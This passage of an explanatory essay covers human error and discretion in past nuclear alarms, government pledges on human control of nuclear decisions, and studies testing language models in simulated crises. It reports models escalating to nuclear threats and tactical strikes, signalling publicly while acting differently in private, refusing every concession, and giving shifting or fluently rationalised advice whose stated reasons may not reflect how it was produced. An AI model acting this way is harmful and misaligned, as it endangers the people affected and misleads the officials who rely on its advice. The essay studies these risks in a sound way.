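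Petrov's case has both, and it is useful in policy arguments. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, arms control scholars have drawn the same lesson from it for four decades, which is to keep people in the loop and protect the time between an alert and a response. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise write that false warnings could have led to mistaken retaliation if a person had not caught the error. The advice may be good, but cases that people remember because someone made the right decision cannot justify it.

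### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air passenger plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's automated Aegis system tracked aircraft and displayed their height, speed and identification signals. Its records show that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off, he fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

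The navy's investigators found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. They concluded that the crew, under the stress of a gun battle, had unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. Commander David Carlson, whose frigate was tracking the same plane, had judged it no threat. Critics also blamed the design of the Aegis display, which did not show directly whether a plane was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare one altitude reading with the next.

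Petrov and Rogers both had a few minutes to interpret a machine's report at a time of high tension. Petrov distrusted a false report, but Rogers's crew misread an accurate one, so always trusting the person over the machine would have been right in 1983 and wrong in 1988. The 1988 case did not involve nuclear weapons, but people watching for a nuclear attack can also see what they expect to see. In January 1995, Russian operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American Trident missile. According to Lewis and colleagues, the radar was working properly and the operators misinterpreted its readings.

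### Is breaking the rules a safeguard?

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human fallibility in a 2026 *Survival* article summarised by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. He argues that people have prevented nuclear war by following common sense rather than their instructions. Following Brodie and Schelling, he holds that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which depend on people. In his view, doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even if they look like flaws in a decision-maker. He would let AI analyse data and make systems more reliable, but not decide whether to launch.

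The table sets his claim against the better-known cases and the *Vincennes*.

| Person | What the rules required | What he did | Effect on the risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Slemon, 1960 | Judge whether the radar warning was real | Doubted it because Khrushchev was in New York | Lowered | Good for the false warning, weaker for his reasoning |
| Curtis LeMay, October 1962 | Advise the president | Urged a surprise attack on Cuba | Would have raised it if Kennedy had agreed | Strong: a tape |
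| Thomas Power, October 1962 | Put SAC on full alert | Also addressed his crews in uncoded English | Probably raised | Strong for the message, weak for his motive |
| Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, October 1962 | Hold fire without Pliyev's order | Had Anderson's plane shot down | Raised | Strong for the shooting, fair for who decided |
| John F. Kennedy, October 1962 | Nothing binding, but he had agreed to attack the missile site | Postponed the attack | Lowered | Strong: a tape |
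| Valentin Savitsky, October 1962 | Use the nuclear torpedo only if the hull was holed | Probably ordered it made ready | Raised | Fair: late witnesses who disagree |
| Vasili Arkhipov, October 1962 | No known power of veto | Probably calmed Savitsky | Lowered | Fair: the same witnesses |
| William Bassett, October 1962 | Launch on a valid order | Delayed and asked for confirmation | Lowered, if it happened | Very weak: one witness, whom other veterans dispute |
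| Gervase Cowell, November 1962 | Treat the signal as a warning of attack | Judged it a fraud and took no action | Lowered | Fair |
| American duty officers, 1979 and 1980 | Check the warning and protect the forces | Rejected the warning, but put crews on alert | Lowered overall | Strong: official records |
| Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | Judge the alarm and report | Reported it as false, though unsure | Lowered, perhaps only slightly | Good for his decision, disputed for the danger |
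| Leonard Perroots, 1983 | No known order, though matching an alert was usual | Did not match the Soviet alert | Probably lowered | Good for his decision, disputed for the danger |
| Will Rogers, 1988 | Defend his ship and identify aircraft | Shot down an airliner | Raised, though not a nuclear case | Strong: the ship's own data |

Of the cases in the table, Grechko and Garbuz's is the clearest breach of an order, and it made war more likely. Power may also have exceeded his orders, with a similar effect. Bassett is the best example of a man refusing to launch, but his story may not be true. Cowell's case supports Orlando's argument better, because he ignored a signal that his own side had set up to warn of war.

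Most of the others who lowered the risk were using discretion that the rules gave them. Perroots, as far as anyone knows, departed from a custom, and Kennedy departed from his own plan. Orlando's two main examples also fit his argument badly. In his account of the 1960 alarm, staff at the radar station traced the signals to the moon before NORAD had informed the president, so the officers corrected the mistake through normal channels. Orlando says Petrov did nothing when procedure required a report, but Petrov did report, and it was his job to say whether the alarm was real.

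Whether it is safe to break the rules depends on what they say. An officer with orders to fire on warning can prevent a war by disobeying, but in Cuba in October 1962 Moscow had ordered its officers not to use nuclear weapons, and disobeying could have started a war. The evidence better supports Orlando's point about time and the ability to reconsider. Kennedy, Petrov and the duty officers of 1979 and 1980 all benefited from being able to wait or check, while Grechko fired because he thought he was running out of time.

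RTVI also reports a second argument from Orlando that is hard to reconcile with his first. He doubts that anyone could guarantee a ban on AI launch decisions, and thinks an attacker who suspected an automatic response, free of conscience or hesitation, would be less likely to attack. He compares this to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains from seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. An automatic response might deter an attack, but if hesitation has kept the peace, it would also remove the safeguard he values against a false warning.

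## AI advice in nuclear crises, 2022–2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use the weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Orlando sets roughly the same limit on AI, at the decision to launch. But a language model could still influence such a decision through the assessments and options that reach a leader, and researchers have begun to test what models recommend in simulated crises.

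### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to some of the work that precedes the decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed only that humans should control the decision itself, though they also called generally for prudence with military AI.

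Congress stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025 a related policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. As a statement of policy, it sets no penalty and bans no particular system.

The United Nations General Assembly went further in December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The first four had already promised human control over nuclear use.

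*Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, a weak source on this subject, claims that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution and that these states objected to its vague language. The resolution's scope may be another reason. It covered whole command systems, including radars, computers and radio links, and governments have automated parts of these for decades. A government could intend to leave the launch decision to its president and still not want the General Assembly to have a say in how it processes radar data.

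American support for broader rules has also weakened. In 2024, a General Assembly committee approved a text on military AI in general by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025, the Assembly adopted a further text on the subject by 167 votes to 5, with the United States among the opponents.

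In October 2026 India told the United Nations that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). The next month Pravda.Ru, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that American, Russian and Chinese officials were discussing an agreement on human control around a summit in Shenzhen. When Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met there on 19 November, they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Analysts thought the meeting was unlikely to settle the three countries' disputes over AI (The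 Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026).

Any agreement would be hard to check because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software in a command post. Pravda.Ru lists proposed safeguards such as physically separating launch systems from any network that runs AI, and passing intelligence to command centres through one-way links with human operators. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need practical agreements of this kind for human launch authority to mean anything.

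### What the promises leave open

A president who personally gives every launch order keeps Biden and Xi's promise, even if software detected the attack, assessed it and ranked the responses. Kennedy had full authority over SIOP-62 but could choose only among options that others had written. A leader whose staff rely on AI could be in a similar position without knowing which parts of the briefing came from it.

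The American wording of 2022 offers somewhat more protection because it requires a person to take part in critical work that informs the decision, but it doesn't specify what that person must do. An officer is in the loop whether they spend an hour checking a model's assessment against the original data or just read the summary and pass it on.

Little is publicly known about how armed forces use AI near nuclear command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American warning systems are already partly automated and that the United States is modernising the networks that connect them to commanders. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then led SAC's successor, US Strategic Command, told a defence conference that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Pravda.Ru reports that the United States uses neural networks to protect nuclear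 facilities against cyberattacks, manage the security of the arsenal, model conflicts and plan logistics. It also reports that no nuclear power has given AI the authority to launch.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, is more worried. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, it says AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safety frameworks, and it wants every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards. None of this shows that a language model has advised anyone about a real nuclear decision. Jensen and colleagues say only that such models are entering defence and national-security work more generally.

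### How AI could help with warning

There is a good argument for using AI before the decision. Agahi thinks it could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information to decision-makers. In the earlier Bayes example, the chance of a real attack in a crisis fell from 91% to about 9% when radar found no missiles. Software could be very valuable if it brought such evidence to officers a few minutes sooner, or flagged that a signal resembled an earlier false alarm.

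AI could also give a leader more time to decide. Suppose a missile will arrive in 25 minutes and officers need ten minutes to assess the warning and set up a conference. If software cuts the ten minutes to six, the president has 19 minutes to think instead of 15. The benefit depends on how people use the extra time, since a commander who shares LeMay's view of preemption might use it to launch a strike earlier.

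Engineers can train an AI detection system on missile tests and simulations, but they have no recording of a real nuclear attack. They also cannot train it on causes of false alarms that nobody has anticipated, as was the case with the moonrise in 1960. In June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because SAC's screens and the Pentagon's showed different attacks. Software that merged the conflicting data into one picture would have hidden that clue, so a useful system would need to flag disagreements between its sources.

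### The first tests of models as decision-makers

Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys examined how people respond to a threat backed by a machine, but could not show what advice an AI system would give. Two research groups published early tests of this in 2024, using models that are now out of date.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and his colleagues had language models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and his colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they changed their choices when the researchers changed the scenario. They also did not reflect meaningful differences between the people they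 were dealing with.

Lamparth's study is especially useful because it includes a human comparison, which most later work lacks. As evidence about particular models, both studies are now mainly of historical interest, but they identified two problems, escalation and sensitivity to wording, that researchers have since looked for in newer models.

### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated crises that lasted many turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models led rival nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, while the other had a stronger army and a leader willing to take risks. The seven scenarios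 included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike.

On each turn a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intent and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. Payne adapted their 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, from Herman Kahn's 1965 "escalation ladder". The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

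Payne also built in accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. The affected side knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
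|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, twelve against rivals and two from playing both sides of a game against itself. If that count is right, GPT-5.2's 14% represents two all-out wars and Gemini's 7% represents one.

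In 95% of Payne's simulated crises, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. They issued alerts, took up threatening postures or staged demonstrations, none of which involved attacking anyone with a nuclear weapon. People have repeated this result loosely. Pravda.Ru, for instance, writes that models resorted to "nuclear blackmail or escalation" in 95% of the crises. Later in the paper, Payne gives the same percentage for games with at least some tactical nuclear use. Both figures may be right, since they count different things, but neither means that the models started an all-out nuclear war in 95% of the games.

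The column for tactical use may overstate how often models launched tactical strikes. Payne ranks a threat of strategic attack above a tactical strike, so a side that only made the threat would apparently count in the tactical column too. In one game, Claude recommended such a threat in its written reasoning because it would create pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use".

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The model had chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one game and an "expanded nuclear campaign" in the other, and the simulation raised each to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these wars as choices, but the main text is clear that they were not. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

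This makes GPT-5.2 look only somewhat more restrained than the raw total does, because its "expanded nuclear campaign" already consisted of several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". It had escalated so far that one accident was enough to cause total war. Schelling's image of a slope that grows steeper fits this case better than his critics' worry that somebody must always choose the final step.

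### What a deadline changed

Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of the open-ended games it played against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score rose from 175 in open-ended games, just above nuclear signalling, to 900 in games with a deadline, above the threat of a strategic attack.

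The game that ended in one of GPT-5.2's accidental wars shows how this could happen. For 18 turns of a crisis over a regime's survival, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and sometimes did less than it had threatened. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 did not follow through on its threats and predicted that it would make an all-out conventional effort on turn 19. GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign instead. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

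These failed forecasts matter if a model is used as an adviser, because all three models were often fairly accurate in calmer play. An official who had seen a model correctly predict an adversary's moves for two weeks would have reason to trust it, and might not notice that the adversary's situation had changed. Human analysts can make the same mistake.

It is less certain that the deadline itself caused the change. Payne wrote deadlines into some scenarios instead of running the same scenario with and without one, and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A losing player on the last turn of a game also has nothing left to protect, while a leader in a real crisis still has a country to protect the next day.

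### No concessions

The options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them. When the models de-escalated, they did so by using less force. The most accommodating action they took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9% of the total.

Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down either. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of them, and after 18% of those at the level of tactical use. These crises therefore lacked the kind of bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

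Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Players competed for territory, and every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war. The prompts also encouraged boldness. They described one leader as unpredictable, and one scenario included a warning to a player that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage.

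The roles complicate Payne's descriptions of the models' personalities too. He calls Gemini "the madman", partly because it wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability, but in some games the prompt had described the leader it was playing that way. His comparison of models in the same scenario is more persuasive. In the alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached the threat of strategic attack within 16. But this compares single games, so chance may explain some of the difference.

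### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI published a much larger but simpler test in August 2026. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based partly on research into past crises. Of these, 76 were about how far to escalate, and the others were about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by inserting different countries and extra sentences. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, shuffling the options every time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

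In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

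The models' advice varied widely by country. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice in the training data or a reasonable reading of the two countries' policies. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The wording of the question also affected some models' answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points. The rate rose by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM and did not change significantly for the other five models. An official who drafts the question could therefore influence the answer without intending to.

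Caution in one area did not carry over to others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate in 69% of its answers about arms control. Nearly every answer about building nuclear weapons opposed doing so.

### An adviser that changes its answer

All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The rate varied widely between models.

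| Model | Prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The 43% figure is less serious than it sounds, because at least four of the five answers agreed on 67% of the prompts, and many disagreements were between similar options, such as threatening conventional force and using it. Shuffling the options probably explains little of the variation, because the models picked each position on the list about equally often. The most serious inconsistency was on the 24% of prompts where a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

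Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question. If a leader's staff ask five times, the chance that at least one answer recommends a nuclear threat is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Somebody who already favours the threat can keep asking until the model agrees, then present that answer as independent advice. A leader who sees only that answer cannot know about the others.

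Staff could reduce this danger by asking the model the same question many times and reporting every answer. They would learn how consistent its recommendation was, but not whether it was right. If 80% of the answers favour a conventional response, that does not mean a conventional response has an 80% chance of working. Developers can also reduce the randomness in how a model picks its words, which tends to make the answers more repeatable but might only hide how close the model had been to recommending something else.

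A consistent adviser is not necessarily a safe one. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of cases. LeMay also gave Kennedy the same advice throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation scenarios.

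Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, while the benchmark counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use at least one in about 28% of games that long. This is still far below 64%, so the setting must matter too, unless Payne's way of counting threats explains the rest. His players had a rival who kept escalating, a position to lose and sometimes a deadline, whereas each benchmark test was a single question with no further turns.

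The benchmark's weakness is that it made the models choose from fixed options, whereas a real adviser could recommend a private message, consult an ally or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues let the models answer "None of the above" in a sample of prompts, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on some condition, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had not allowed. The benchmark therefore probably makes models seem more opposed to arms control than they are. Its escalation results seem somewhat more reliable, because the models rejected those options less often.

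Neither test put the same questions to people. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games during the Cold War found that the officials and officers who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that Payne's models were unusually willing to use them, but the games and the players' instructions were different. Payne notes that his models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as many as Kennedy and his advisers recorded on tape. Kennedy and his advisers could have died as a result of a bad decision, while the models faced no comparable risk.

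Both tests also covered only particular versions of the models. Jensen and colleagues used later versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne did, and developers have since released newer ones. A newer model might be more restrained, but its better performance in other subjects doesn't guarantee that. The language a model reasons in may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English.

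### How far people defer to machines

Human control is a safeguard against bad advice only if people are willing to reject that advice. "Automation bias" is the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. "Algorithm aversion" is the opposite tendency, to distrust advice because it comes from a machine.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for both over-reliance on AI and distrust of it in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. The results suggest that a brief introduction to AI may leave officials more trusting than they should be, though a survey of the public cannot show how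 a president or a general would behave.

Soldiers have also deferred to machines in war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Telling operators to be more sceptical might have helped in 2003 but could have done harm on the *Vincennes*, where the machine's data were correct.

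A more reliable machine can make the problem worse, because people stop checking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system makes a serious error in 1 case in 100, and that officers who know its faults catch nine out of ten errors. One error per 1,000 cases gets past them. Engineers then reduce the system's error rate to 1 in 1,000, but the officers now trust it and catch only one error in ten, so 0.9 errors per 1,000 cases still get through. The machine is ten times as reliable, but the machine and officers together are only slightly safer. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would find it harder to doubt a warning than Petrov did.

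Language models add another difficulty because they can explain their recommendations fluently. When GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes in Payne's game, it called them "controlled", a word that might reassure a tired official with little time to check. The official could ask the model for its reasons, as Kennedy asked LeMay for his, but the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that produced its answer.
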